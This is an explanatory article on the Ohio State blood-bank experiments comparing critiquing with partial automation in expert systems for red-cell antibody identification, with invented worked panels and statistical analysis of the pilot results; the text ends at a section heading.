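# The Ohio State blood-bank experiments on critiquing and partial automation

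## How technologists identify antibodies, and where they go wrong

The Ohio State blood-bank experiments, most of them from the 1990s, were studies of how medical technologists, the laboratory staff who test patients' blood before a transfusion, work with a computer that is usually but not always right. The computer ran an expert system, a program that reasons with rules drawn from human experts. A group at Ohio State University that included the industrial engineer Philip J. Smith gave such a program two roles. In partial automation, the program completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In critiquing, the technologist did the analysis and the program alerted the technologist when it detected a possible error. A pilot study of 32 technologists compared the two roles. A later study of 37 practitioners at seven hospitals compared a fuller critiquing system, the Antibody IDentification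 Assistant (AIDA), to the same software with its critiques switched off.

Both experiments used the same laboratory task, identifying the antibodies in a patient's blood. A technologist can do most of it on a single worksheet, and can make mistakes there that leave no visible sign.

### What a missed antibody can do

Red blood cells carry antigens, inherited surface markers that differ between people. The familiar ones are A, B and D (D determines whether a blood type is "positive" or "negative"), but blood banks also deal with others, such as E, K, Fya and Jka. A patient who receives cells with an antigen they lack may make an antibody against it, called an alloantibody. Pregnancy can have the same effect, because the fetus may have inherited from its father an antigen that the mother lacks. Austin Community College's *Panel Case Studies* therefore has students ask about past pregnancies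 and transfusions before they look at any test result.

Only 2 to 6 per cent of patients make alloantibodies, according to Manduzio's *Alloantibody Identification* (2024). The rate is far higher in people who need many transfusions. *A Case Report of Red Blood Cell Alloimmunization and Delayed Hemolytic Transfusion Reaction* (2024) puts it at 18 to 37 per cent for patients with sickle cell disease.

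The danger comes with the next transfusion, because the immune system responds slowly and weakly to a foreign antigen the first time but quickly and strongly the second. If the new blood carries the same antigen, the patient's antibodies attach to the donor cells and destroy them. The same case report describes how this can cause life-threatening anaemia between 24 hours and 28 days after the transfusion, late enough for doctors to mistake it for something else. Alloantibodies outside the A and B system are a leading cause of transfusion-related deaths, according to Powers, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2010), in *Identification and evaluation of false-negative antibody screens*. Once someone has identified the antibody, the blood bank can simply choose units that lack the matching antigen.

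### From the blood type to a final answer

In *Two RED systems*, Josephson and Josephson (2009) list four main jobs of a blood bank: typing the blood for A, B, O and Rh, screening it for other antibodies, identifying any that turn up, and checking that the donor's blood is compatible. For the screen, a quick test, the technologist mixes the patient's serum or plasma with three samples of red cells whose antigens the supplier has determined. All three come from group O donors, so that the antibodies against A and B that most people naturally carry do not interfere. If none of the samples reacts, either the patient has no such antibody or the test cannot detect it. If any sample reacts, the technologist goes on to a panel, which is a larger set of test cells with known antigens (eleven cells in Manduzio's panels).

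A reaction means that the cells clump together, and in the traditional tube method the technologist looks for clumping at three points, or phases. Haywood, Moulds and Bryant (2011), in *Determination of optimal method for antibody identification in a reference laboratory*, follow this sequence, and Rahorst (2020), in *Antibody detection & identification*, teaches the same three readings for the screen:

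- Immediate spin. The technologist mixes serum and cells, spins the tube in a centrifuge and reads it at once, at room temperature. Antibodies of the large IgM type can clump cells by themselves, and many that react only in the cold are harmless to the patient.
- LISS. The technologist adds a low-ionic-strength solution (hence the name), which helps antibodies to bind, warms the tube to 37°C and reads it again. A reaction at body temperature is more worrying.
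- IgG, also called the antiglobulin phase. Smaller antibodies of the IgG type coat the cells without clumping them. The technologist washes away whatever has not attached and adds a reagent that binds to human IgG and so links the coated cells together. Most of the dangerous alloantibodies show up here.

The technologist grades each reaction from 0, for no reaction, to 4+. In a tube, 4+ is one solid clump and 1+ is a scatter of small ones. *Antibody Identification*, a casebook edited by Hamilton, Johnson and Rudmann (2013), opens with a key to the phases and grades; Sally Rudmann was also a member of the Ohio State group. The phase of a reaction suggests the type of antibody. A mixture of strengths across the panel may mean that more than one antibody is present, or that a single antibody reacts more strongly with cells that carry a double dose of its antigen, one from each parent.

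The technologist next rules out antibodies using the cells that did not react. If one of these cells carries an antigen, the patient probably has no antibody against that antigen, so the technologist crosses that antibody off. Laboratories differ on how much evidence this takes. Manduzio asks for two non-reacting double-dose cells for most antibodies, while a sample case from the professional association AABB requires only one. A single-dose cell is weaker evidence because a weak antibody may not react with it. In *Introduction to Antibody Identification*, Rhees works through a panel in which the correct answer is anti-E but one single-dose E-positive cell does not react. A technologist who accepted that cell as sufficient evidence would have wrongly ruled out anti-E.

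### A small panel, worked through

The following panel is invented and much smaller than a real one. A plus means that the cell carries enough of the antigen for a single non-reacting cell to rule out the corresponding antibody. The last column gives the reactions in the IgG phase. All cells were negative in the two earlier phases.

| Cell | E | K | Fya | Jka | S | Reaction (IgG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
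| 1 | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | 3+ |
| 2 | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | 3+ |
| 3 | + | + | + | + | 0 | 3+ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | 0 |

The technologist starts with the cells that did not react. Cell 4 carries Fya and S, which rules out anti-Fya and anti-S. Cell 5 carries Jka, which rules out anti-Jka. Cell 6 rules out nothing more, so anti-E and anti-K remain possible.

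Anti-E fits perfectly, because the three cells with E reacted and the three without it did not. Anti-K alone does not fit, because cell 1 reacted and has no K. The patient could still have anti-K as well as anti-E. Cells 2 and 3, the only K-positive cells on this panel, are also E-positive, so they would react to anti-E whether or not anti-K was present. The panel therefore can't show whether the patient has anti-K, and a technologist who stopped at anti-E could miss it. This problem, in which the reactions of one antibody hide the evidence for another, is called masking.

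The way out is to test a cell chosen for the purpose, one that is E-negative and K-positive:

| Cell | E | K | Fya | Jka | S | Reaction (IgG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 | ? |

Anti-E cannot react with cell 7, and cell 5 has already excluded anti-Jka. If cell 7 does not react, anti-K is ruled out and the patient has only anti-E. If it reacts, the patient also has anti-K. In that case, a technologist who had stopped at anti-E would have ordered E-negative blood without checking it for K, and the patient could have received a K-positive unit.

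Real panels have the same gaps. In the panel Rhees works through, anti-E accounts for the reactions, but the only Fya-positive cell also carries E, so anti-Fya cannot be ruled out until an E-negative, Fya-positive cell from a second panel does not react.

Technologists can also test the patient's own cells for the antigen. Nobody makes an alloantibody against an antigen they have, so if the patient's cells carry K, anti-K is very unlikely. St. Agnes Hospital's *Antibody Identification* (2007) calls for this test whenever an antibody is found in a patient for the first time. It also warns that the result may mislead if the patient has had a transfusion in the last three months, since some of the cells in the sample may be a donor's. If the hospital's staff can't rule out a common antibody, they consider sending the problem to a reference laboratory, and give blood that lacks the antigen it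 targets.

### Three positive, three negative

Rule-outs narrow the list of candidate antibodies. Before accepting a candidate, many laboratories want at least three cells that carry its antigen and react, and at least three that lack the antigen and don't react. The invented panel meets this standard exactly for anti-E.

The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose that three of six cells react for reasons that have nothing to do with E. There are

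6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways of choosing which three those are, all equally likely, and only one of the twenty picks out precisely the three E-positive cells. The probability of so good a match by accident is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05, the customary threshold for statistical significance. Some laboratories accept less. St. Agnes Hospital asks for two and two, and *A comparison of three column agglutination tests for red blood cell alloantibody identification* (2020) cites guidelines under which a panel needs at least two cells of each kind for the main antigens. Four cells divide into two pairs in only six ways, so the same reasoning gives 1 in 6, about 0.17.

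The calculation behind the 0.05 rule gives the probability of the pattern if the antibody were not the cause, which people often confuse with the probability that the antibody is the cause. Rhees tells students that the rule gives a 95 per cent chance that the identification is correct, and Waselk and Henry-Stanley, in *Antibody Identification*, also speak of 95 per cent confidence, but the calculation supports neither statement. It treats anti-E as the only candidate, whereas a technologist who compares the reactions with a dozen antigens is more likely to find an accidental match. It also doesn't show whether a second antibody is present. In the invented panel, anti-E passes the test in full with or without anti-K.

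### Why the task is hard

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. *Abduction by Classification and Assembly* (Josephson, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 1986) sets out the pattern: there are some data, a hypothesis would explain them if it were true, no other hypothesis explains them as well, and so the hypothesis is probably correct. Unlike a deduction, an abduction can have true premises and a false conclusion. How far to trust it depends on how good the explanation is in itself, how clearly it beats the alternatives, how thoroughly somebody has looked for alternatives, and how serious a mistake would be.

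The paper came out of earlier work at Ohio State on a program called RED, which identified red-cell antibodies on its own. Patricia Strohm, a blood-bank technologist, and John Svirbely, a physician, supplied its expertise, and both later took part in the studies of human error. RED's designers had to allow for patients with several antibodies at once, which means that n possible antibodies give 2ⁿ possible combinations. St. Agnes Hospital lists twelve common antibodies that its staff must exclude, which makes 4,096 combinations. The program's second version worked with 54 elementary hypotheses, or about 18 quadrillion combinations, though many of these contradict themselves. That is too many to store a pattern for each, so a person or a program has to assemble the answer from individual hypotheses, which overlap in what they explain.

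RED-2 handled overlap by keeping a hypothesis as indispensable if some finding had no other plausible explanation, and dropping any part that added nothing to the explanation. On the invented panel, anti-E is indispensable because of cell 1, and anti-K is superfluous. This is sound inference, since a conclusion that makes fewer claims is more likely to be true. But "anti-E" may be the best explanation of the six reactions and still be unsafe to act on, because the patient could also have anti-K, and missing it can cause harm. Much of a technologist's work is excluding antibodies that aren't needed to explain the data.

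In *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system to teach diagnostic reasoning*, Smith, Obradovich and colleagues (1998) name masking and noisy data among the features that make antibody identification a classic case of abduction. Masking gets worse as more cells react. In the AABB sample case, crossing out does not eliminate anti-C, -D, -E, -K or -Fya, because every cell with any of those antigens reacted. Pattern matching, the natural shortcut, also fails here. NSCC's *Antibody Identification (Matching or Exclusion)* warns students that matching can find only one antibody, and two antibodies together may even produce the pattern of a third that is absent.

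A weak or missing reaction can depend on the test method as much as on the patient. Haywood and colleagues tested 254 patient samples with three standard methods, in tubes, in gel and on a solid surface, and all three agreed on the identification in only 115. The samples had gone to a reference laboratory, so they were probably harder than average.

The technologist also has to choose each test in turn, based on what they believe so far. Cell 7, for example, is an obvious choice only to someone who has noticed that anti-K has not been ruled out. The patient has to wait during this process, which Rhees says can take several hours. St. Agnes Hospital tells its staff to warn the patient's caregivers of the delay as soon as an identification begins.

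### The error studies of 1991

The group studied the errors people make before building a system to catch them. Smith, Miller and colleagues (1991) reported four studies of medical technology students and practising technologists in *An empirical evaluation of the performance of antibody identification tasks*, published in *Transfusion*. Both students and practitioners made significant numbers of errors. The abstract gives figures for only one study, in which 16 technologists made 41 errors in 1,057 cases over a year.

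*Procedural errors in antibody identification*, a companion paper by Strohm, Smith and colleagues (1991), classifies those errors as either failures to follow the laboratory's protocol or wrong answers. All 41 errors, 3.88 per cent of the workups, were failures of protocol, and no technologist named the wrong antibody. In 25 of them, the technologist had chosen the wrong cells for ruling out an underlying alloantibody. The other 16 were clerical errors and slips, meaning small mistakes and lapses of memory.

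So the 3.88 per cent is not a misdiagnosis rate, but the result is less reassuring than it first appears. About one workup in 42 contained an error in ruling out antibodies, the step that protects a patient from a masked antibody. The final answers were still right, presumably because the antibody that had not been properly excluded was absent. Most patients have no second antibody, so a faulty rule-out usually doesn't lead to a wrong answer. In the group's experiments, however, students and working technologists did sometimes miss an antibody or name the wrong one. Test cases may well be harder than a normal day's work, which would explain part of the difference.

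Slips are the easiest errors to understand. A technologist who knows what to do reads the wrong row, or rules out anti-K using a cell that lacks the K antigen.

Other errors occur because the technologist never learned a rule or does not know when it stops being reliable. While developing AIDA, the group found that many students and laboratory staff had serious difficulty identifying weak antibodies or several antibodies at once, according to *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor*, a later study of a teaching version of the program. On one test case, none of the students an instructor was about to teach with that version got the right answer.

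Biased reasoning is harder for an observer to detect. The technologist has the knowledge but relies on a shortcut that usually works, such as accepting the first antibody that fits, and then picks cells that can only confirm it. Smith and colleagues wrote that commonly used heuristics are fallible. The 25 faulty rule-outs could have come from haste, ignorance or biased reasoning, because all three can produce the same error on the worksheet.

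Technologists also report antibodies that are not in the serum. In 1990 the College of American Pathologists sent test samples to its member laboratories, and Cooper, Walker and colleagues (1993), in *The 1990 Comprehensive Blood Bank Surveys of the College of American Pathologists*, found good performance overall but a recurrent problem with these false reports, including reports of anti-E and anti-K. A false report is less dangerous than a missed antibody, but it makes the blood bank look for special units that the patient does not need.

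Smith and colleagues concluded that the best protection was a strategy that made people collect converging evidence, meaning support for the answer from independent tests and lines of reasoning. This guards against both slips and bad shortcuts, because two separate checks seldom fail for the same reason. Suppose the technologist in the invented case crosses off anti-E by accident. Anti-K cannot explain cell 1, so St. Agnes Hospital's rule that the answer must account for every positive reaction would expose the mistake at once. If the technologist accidentally crosses off anti-K instead, anti-E still explains every positive reaction, and the worksheet looks complete. Only a different kind of evidence, such as cell 7 or a test of the patient's own cells for K, could reveal the error.

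Strohm and colleagues proposed three remedies: better panel layout and cell selection, a careful review of each workup before transfusion, and computer aids that detect faulty rule-outs or missing test results. Review before transfusion is hard to guarantee. At St. Agnes Hospital, the technologist must review the study before issuing blood, but a second person may review it up to one business day later, when the patient may already have received the unit. A computer could check each rule-out as the technologist made it, provided its rules were right for the case.

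## When the computer's rules run out, and the two roles it can play

No expert system for antibody identification has rules that are right for every case. Designers write the rules in advance, based on the cases they and their experts can think of, and some patients' blood doesn't fit any of those cases. Engineers call the resulting failures brittleness. The Ohio State group assumed that any program they built would be brittle, and asked what role the program should play.

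### What counts as brittleness

An expert system is brittle when it fails on cases that its designers did not anticipate or adequately provide for. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, attribute brittleness to the designer's inability to foresee, and design for, every situation that could arise in use. A brittle program can perform excellently on cases within its knowledge and give wrong answers on cases just outside it, and its output may look the same either way.

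The definition includes situations that the designers knew about but handled poorly. For example, everyone in a blood bank knows that weak antibodies exist, but a program can still lack a good rule for them.

A brittle program does exactly what its designers intended, unlike a program with a bug, which might look up the column for E when it should look up the column for e. One way to tell the two faults apart is to have a careful person apply the written rule by hand. If that person reaches the same wrong answer, the fault is in the rule, and debugging will not remove it.

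A brittle rule-based program gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same data, so running it again, or running a second copy as a check, will not catch the error. A tired technologist, by contrast, may cross off the wrong antibody on Monday and get the same case right on Tuesday. The program's failures also cluster, so one that is right on 95 per cent of a hospital's cases may be wrong on nearly every case of one rare kind.

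A technologist who mistakenly types 0 for a cell that reacted 2+ will get a bad conclusion from a sound rule. In a brittle case, however, the technologist has read the tubes and typed the results correctly and has used the program as its designers meant, so better training in how to use the software would not help.

### A careful rule and a weak antibody

One example rule from the Ohio State work is that anti-e can be ruled out if a cell that carries e but not E shows no reaction in any of the three phases.

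The rule requires a cell with e and no E. E and e are alternative forms of one antigen, and everybody inherits one form from each parent, so such a cell carries a double dose of e, which makes it better evidence. The rule also requires a 0 in every phase, not just one.

It can still fail when the antibody is weak. A 0 may mean that the patient has no anti-e, or that the patient has too little of it to clump the cells visibly. AABB guidance warns that when a patient has two antibodies, the weaker one quite often fails to react with some of the cells that carry its antigen. Beaumont Hospitals' *Interpretation of Antibody Investigations* (2022) therefore allows staff to exclude an antibody "tentatively" based on a non-reacting cell. A technologist can remember for the rest of the workup that the exclusion is tentative, but a program that simply deletes anti-e from a list keeps no record of the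 doubt unless its designers provided for one.

An illustration with invented numbers gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose that a patient has a weak anti-e, which fails to react with any given e-positive cell 20 per cent of the time. The panel has four cells that carry e but not E, and the four reactions are independent. Any one of these cells can trigger the rule, so the program keeps anti-e on the list only if all four react. The probability of that is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the probability of a wrong rule-out is

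1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

or about 59 per cent.

The chance of a wrong rule-out rises with the number of suitable cells, from 20 per cent with one to 36 per cent with two and 89 per cent with ten. More tests ought to give more information, but the rule uses only the cell that did not react and ignores the ones that did. In about seven out of ten of the wrong rule-outs with four cells, the other three cells have all reacted, so a technologist who looked at the four together would have good reason to suspect a weak anti-e.

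The 59 per cent applies only to patients who have such an antibody, and most do not. It also assumes that the four cells react independently. If the serum contains too little antibody for the test method, the cells will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case, where all four react or none does, the chance of a wrong rule-out drops back to 20 per cent.

Designers could make the rule stricter. If it required two non-reacting cells, the chance of error in the illustration would fall to

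1 − 0.8⁴ − (4 × 0.2 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.18

The stricter rule leaves more antibodies on the list, especially when masking leaves few usable cells, so the technologist must test more cells to exclude them. An even weaker antibody could still cause the stricter rule to fail. Designers can increase the range of cases a program handles correctly in this way, but some cases will always fall outside it.

### RED and RedSoar

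The early Ohio State programs were good but incomplete. RED-2, the second version of the program described earlier, began by matching each of its stored hypotheses to the case. It either discarded the hypothesis or gave it a plausibility rating and a list of the reactions it could explain. The program then took the most significant unexplained reaction, added the most plausible hypothesis that would explain it, worked out what remained unexplained, and repeated the process until it could explain nothing more. This procedure is efficient, but it depends on the early rule-outs, because the program never reconsidered an antibody it had discarded during matching, even if that antibody might have been useful later.

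RED's plausibility ratings were symbolic labels. As Josephson and Josephson point out, RED did not use explicitly probabilistic methods, so it did not do the kind of calculation shown above for anti-e.

Josephson and colleagues report that a 1986 evaluation found RED-2's answers almost always clinically acceptable, even in complex cases. RedSoar, a later program for the same task built on the general problem-solving system Soar, solved 81 per cent of cases correctly. The two results are hard to compare, because an answer can be clinically acceptable without being exactly right, and because results depend heavily on how difficult the test cases are. But a technologist who reported every RedSoar answer without checking it would have been wrong on about one in five of those cases.

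Commercial software now interprets panels automatically, and its record is also imperfect. *Performance Evaluation of the New Integrated Antibody Identification Software IH-AbID* (2023), Bio-Rad's study of its own software, reports strict agreement with a human operator on 92 per cent of 48 samples. The operator could not see the program's answers, and 34 of the samples contained only one antibody. In two samples, the program identified the correct antibodies but also listed another as "possible".

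### Four ways to divide the work

A hospital that uses such a program has to decide who makes the first judgement and who checks it. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Role of the computer | Who judges first | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The computer, on the whole case | Nobody, case by case |
| Automation with human review | The computer, on the whole case | The technologist |
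| Partial automation on request | The computer on the subtasks that the technologist hands over, the technologist on the rest | The technologist |
| Critiquing | The technologist | The computer, after which the technologist decides whether to change anything |

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared critiquing with partial automation on request in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (2020, first published in 1996). They wanted to know how well technologists stayed "in the loop" when the computer played each role, meaning that they kept applying their own expertise and used the computer as a tool. More errors occurred with partial automation.

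Suppose the patient with the weak anti-e also has a strong antibody that accounts for every positive reaction, and the program contains the fallible rule. Under full automation, the program reports only the strong antibody, and nobody looks further. A technologist who did review that answer would find that it fits the reactions, and would have to think of an antibody missing from the report. Under partial automation, the technologist asks for the rule-outs and receives a worksheet with anti-e wrongly crossed off among a dozen antibodies crossed off correctly. Under critiquing, the worksheet starts blank, and the technologist has to look at the e-positive cells to decide about anti-e.

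The rule is equally wrong in all four arrangements, but they differ in whether anyone has a reason to look at the reactions before the computer gives a conclusion about them.

### Cases on the boundary

A technologist who requests automatic rule-outs and then reads them can fairly be called a reviewer for that subtask, since the computer judges first and the technologist checks. This holds only if the technologist goes back to the cells instead of just glancing down the list. Under partial automation on request, however, review is only a small part of the technologist's job. The technologist still decides whether to ask for the rule-outs, chooses further cells to test and puts together the final answer.

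The same button can also serve as a check. A technologist could work through the rule-outs by hand, then request the computer's version and look for differences. This is closer to critiquing because the person judges first, although the technologist has to find the discrepancies without help. The computer's role here depends on the order of work, which may differ between two people using identical software.

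Spell-checkers are critics by this definition, because they flag possible errors in what the writer has written. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, accepts them as critics but calls them algorithmic, to distinguish them from expert critiquing systems, which use knowledge of a field. Spell-checkers also have both of the faults a brittle critic can have. They flag correct surnames that are not in their dictionaries, and a simple one misses "form" typed for "from". Software that changes the word without asking is not a critic, because in critiquing the user makes the decision.

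### The argument for automation

A correctly programmed computer eliminates whole classes of error, including slips, such as reading the wrong row at the end of a night shift, and faulty rule-outs like those in the 1991 study. It also applies the laboratory's standard the same way to every patient, which matters when the standard is complicated, such as one that requires two double-dose cells for some antibodies and one cell of any kind for others.

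Partial automation also saves labour, because a computer completes the rule-outs at once. Its supporters can argue that handing over routine work makes sense because it leaves the technologist more time for harder work, such as choosing the next cell to test. Hospitals use software this way. HMC Transfusion Services Laboratory's *Using RCAID for Antibody Identification* explains to staff how to use a web-based program that runs a rule-out analysis on the cells and criteria they select.

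This argument depends on being able to separate routine work cleanly from judgement. Ruling out other antibodies is routine when there is a single strong antibody, but when the antibody is weak, deciding whether to believe a 0 is among the hardest judgements in the case. The technologist may not know which situation applies until they have looked at the reactions.

The usual answer to brittleness is to keep a person as reviewer, who can reject an answer that looks wrong. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) describes the problem with this as a "decision burden", in which users must accept or reject a solution they did not help work out and may not fully understand.

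### The argument for critiquing

The idea of a program that comments on a person's own solution came partly from medicine. Perry Miller popularised it in the 1986 book *Expert Critiquing Systems*, and Irandoust credits Miller with the first use of "critic" for such a program. Similar work was already under way. According to Hagglund, researchers on medical advice programs had recognised that reasonably competent users would have their own preferences, which might conflict with the program's advice. The HELP system, described in 1983, monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a contraindication, a reason not to give the treatment.

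Gerhard Fischer and colleagues came to critiquing from design. In 1987 they built a critic for Lisp programs, and they later built critics into design software. Nobody can fully specify a design problem at the start, so a complete expert system is unrealistic, but a program can still comment usefully on a draft. Fischer and colleagues expected such criticism to reduce errors, increase people's knowledge and help them understand one another.

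Irandoust describes a critic as taking two inputs, the problem and the user's partial or final solution, whereas an ordinary expert system takes only the problem and computes an answer. The technologist therefore has to reason about the case before the critic can respond. This is the main attraction of critiquing in the blood bank, because technologists apply their knowledge of weak antibodies to every case, including those the program's rules do not cover.

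Critics can also work with less knowledge. Hagglund distinguishes differential critics, which compare the user's solution to a standard one and so need their own correct answer, from analytical critics, which evaluate aspects of the user's proposal directly. If a technologist rules out anti-K using a cell that lacks K, an analytical critic can flag the error without identifying the patient's antibodies. In principle, it could catch most of the faulty rule-outs and slips in the 1991 study, even on cases the program could not solve.

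Hagglund also sees practical advantages in critics. A laboratory can start using a critic while its knowledge is still partial, whereas a conventional expert system needs reasonably complete knowledge first. A critic can also allow for disagreement among experts, because it does not have to recommend a single solution. That would suit a field in which laboratories have different standards for ruling out an antibody. But Hagglund considers a critiquing system typically harder to build than a conventional one for the same task, since it must respond to many ways of approaching the problem. A critic that covers only a few kinds of error avoids much of this work but misses the other kinds.

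Some of the case for critiquing rested on hoped-for benefits. Irandoust observes that writers on the subject generally define critiquing by its expected or observed effects, such as deeper reflection and learning, and not by what it is. Fischer's reasoning also applies only partly to blood banks. Antibody identification has a right answer, and RED-2 usually found an acceptable one, so a blood bank could not justify critiquing by arguing that no program could do the whole job. It had to argue that people catch more of the program's failures when they have done the analysis themselves.

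Critiquing also saves no labour, since the technologist still does all the work. And a critic can be as brittle as any other program. If it contains the fallible rule about anti-e and the technologist wrongly crosses off anti-e because of a single 0, the critic gives no warning, and the technologist may take this as confirmation. If the technologist sensibly leaves anti-e on the list, the critic may warn against that. Hagglund suggested that a system with only partial knowledge of a problem should indicate to the user how reliable its comments are, and the designers of AIDA later built in safeguards of this kind.

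## The pilot experiment: automatic subtasks compared with critiquing

Guerlain and colleagues compared partial automation with critiquing in a pilot study of 32 certified medical technologists. The automating design led to 29 per cent more errors than the critiquing design.

According to the group's 1995 conference abstract, the automated assistant, unlike the critic, caused new errors where the system was not fully competent.

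The participants were working professionals, so the result can't be attributed to students still learning the task. But the abstract of the 1996 paper gives only the percentage, not the number of errors, the size of each group, the number of cases or how the technologists made their errors. Without those numbers, "29 per cent more errors" in a study of 32 people could be a large effect or almost nothing.

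### Two kinds of help

The group had already built both kinds of help into the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, a program for students. Miller, Smith and colleagues, including Guerlain, describe it in detail in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (1993). The pilot's software may have worked differently, but the tutor is a concrete example of what a technologist might have seen.

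The student chose tests from a menu and marked each antibody on the screen as "ruled out", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" or "confirmed". The marks gave the computer a record of the student's reasoning. Without them, a critiquing program could check only the final answer.

If a student ruled out anti-s using a cell that carried both s and S, and so only a single dose of s, the tutor immediately flagged the error and explained the risk. It also flagged the error if a student ruled out anti-Fya using enzyme-treated red cells. Enzymes destroy the reactions of anti-Fya, so a 0 on those cells is no evidence that the antibody is absent.

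The tutor also offered help on request through a "Show Interpretation" button, which displayed what the computer concluded from the results on the screen. In one example, the patient has anti-Lea and anti-Fya. The screening cells suggest one antibody that reacts at immediate spin and another that reacts in the antiglobulin phase, and the computer puts an arrow under each of the two likely candidates. An arrow appeared only where the student had failed to draw the right conclusion. Students could press the button at any time but were told to try interpreting the data themselves first.

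In the pilot's automating design, the computer completed the subtask itself, so a technologist could get a set of conclusions without working them out. This help is understandably appealing, and one student who used the tutor remarked that "if you don't have a clue, it gives you a clue". But a technologist with no clue about a weak antibody is also badly placed to notice when the computer is wrong.

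On ordinary cases, the two designs should prevent many of the same errors. The instructor of two classes that used the tutor was surprised at how many students made mistakes with ideas as basic as ruling out on non-reacting cells. A computer with sound rules can prevent those mistakes whether it does the subtask itself or critiques the person's work. A difference between the designs is more likely where the rules are unsound.

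### What the 29 per cent refers to

Later accounts of the pilot differ from the abstract on which cases the 29 per cent figure covers. The abstract reports an increase in errors without limiting it to any type of case. Irandoust writes that misdiagnosis rates "increased by 29%" for users of the automated system on a single case in which the system's knowledge was brittle, and reports no statistical difference between the designs on cases within the system's competence. Irandoust does not give the number of participants, but the two conditions and the figure match the pilot. A later handbook chapter gives 31 per cent and limits it to cases in which the system's knowledge was incomplete.

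The 29 per cent increase is also ambiguous. If 10 per cent of answers were wrong under critiquing, the increase could mean that about 13 per cent (10 × 1.29) or 39 per cent (10 + 29) were wrong under automation.

In a small study, the difference between per cent and percentage points can amount to several people. If 16 technologists used each design and seven of those with the critic misdiagnosed the case outside the system's competence, nine wrong answers in the automating group would be an increase of 29 per cent (9/7 is about 1.29). An increase of 31 percentage points would require twelve wrong answers, five more than with the critic instead of two. A gap of two people out of 16 would often occur by chance.

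Groups of 16 may also help to explain why the gap is 29 points in one account and 31 in another. Each person makes up 6.25 per cent of such a group, so the gap on one case can be 25 points (four people) or 31 points (five people), but not 29. Unequal groups could produce a gap of 29 points. For example, the gap would be 29.4 points if five of 17 people were wrong in one group and none of 15 in the other.

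Both figures may be right and measure different things. The following results are invented and assume 16 people in each group and four cases, one of them outside the system's competence.

| Design | Wrong answers on the case outside the system's competence | Wrong answers on the other three cases | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiquing | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Partial automation | 10 | 12 | 22 |

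In one possible set of numbers, the automating group makes 22 errors and the critiquing group 17, which is 29 per cent more, as in the abstract. All five extra errors come from the case outside the system's competence, so the gap on that case is five people in 16, or 31 points, as in the handbook chapter. This would also fit the 1995 abstract, and it would mean that Irandoust attached the overall figure to the single case by mistake. But many other sets of numbers would fit, and the abstract's "errors" might include faulty steps as well as wrong final answers, so the discrepancy remains unsettled.

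The 1995 abstract, Irandoust and the handbook chapter agree that the difference occurred in cases where the system's knowledge was inadequate, and the 1996 abstract is compatible with that. The experimenters therefore probably found the difference mainly in such cases. The four accounts do not independently confirm the effect, however, since they all appear to describe the same 32 people.

### What people in the automating group were doing

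The accounts also describe the automating condition in three ways. In the abstract, the computer completes subtasks on request. In Irandoust's version, it performs the task. In the handbook chapter, the person "critiqued" the computer.

A person who critiques the computer has to find fault with a finished piece of analysis, while someone who requests subtasks still does the rest of the analysis. If the computer performed the whole task, the pilot would test full automation with human review, and a laboratory could not learn much from the result about a button that fills in the rule-outs.

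The abstract is the best guide here because the experimenters wrote it about their own study, and it says explicitly that the computer acted "upon request". The handbook's wording may be a loose description of the same thing, since a technologist who requests rule-outs is supposed to check them. But "critiqued" suggests that the technologists actually checked them, which the abstract does not say.

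### What 32 people can show

Suppose again that the researchers randomly divided the technologists into two groups of 16, and that on the case outside the system's competence, five people in the automating group were wrong and nobody in the critiquing group was. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, starts by assuming that the design made no difference. Under that assumption, the same five people would have been wrong in either group, and they all ended up in the automating group by chance.

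The size of that luck is easy to work out. The first of the five can be in either group. That group has 15 of the remaining 31 places, so the second person joins the first with probability 15/31, the third joins them with probability 14/30, and so on:

15/31 × 14/30 × 13/29 × 12/28 ≈ 0.043

A split this lopsided, in either direction, would therefore happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

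The same gap of five people is much weaker evidence if the critiquing group made some errors too:

| Wrong with automation (of 16) | Wrong with critiquing (of 16) | Gap in percentage points | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 31 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1 | 31 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 3 | 31 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 5 | 31 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this unusual if the design made no difference. It rises down the table because chance can divide 15 errors unevenly in more ways than it can divide five. A case that an expert system gets wrong is probably hard for people too, so the critiquing group seems more likely to have made some errors than none. If the 29 per cent was really nine wrong answers against seven, the p-value would be about 0.72, which is no evidence that the design made a difference.

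With eight wrong answers against three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from about −2 to +56 percentage points (by Newcombe's method, which suits small groups). The data are consistent with a critic that prevents most of the errors or one that makes no difference, but they are hard to reconcile with a large advantage for automation on that case.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate the differences that are published as significant. With 16 people in each group, a gap on a single case must be at least five people to reach the 5 per cent threshold. If the true difference were 15 points, a significant result in a study of this size would overstate it at least twofold. So even a reader convinced that critiquing was better should expect the real advantage to be smaller than 29 or 31 points.

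The same arithmetic applies to the cases within the system's competence, for which Irandoust reports no statistical difference between the two designs. Four wrong answers in one group and none in the other would be a gap of 25 points, but the p-value would be 0.10, so a researcher would still report no statistical difference. Partial automation could therefore have been noticeably better or worse than critiquing on these cases without a study of 32 people detecting it.

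These calculations assume that each technologist used only one design. If everyone used both, on different cases, each person would serve as their own comparison, and the same number of people would give a more precise answer. The researchers would, however, have had to make sure that the cases were equally hard.

### One hard case

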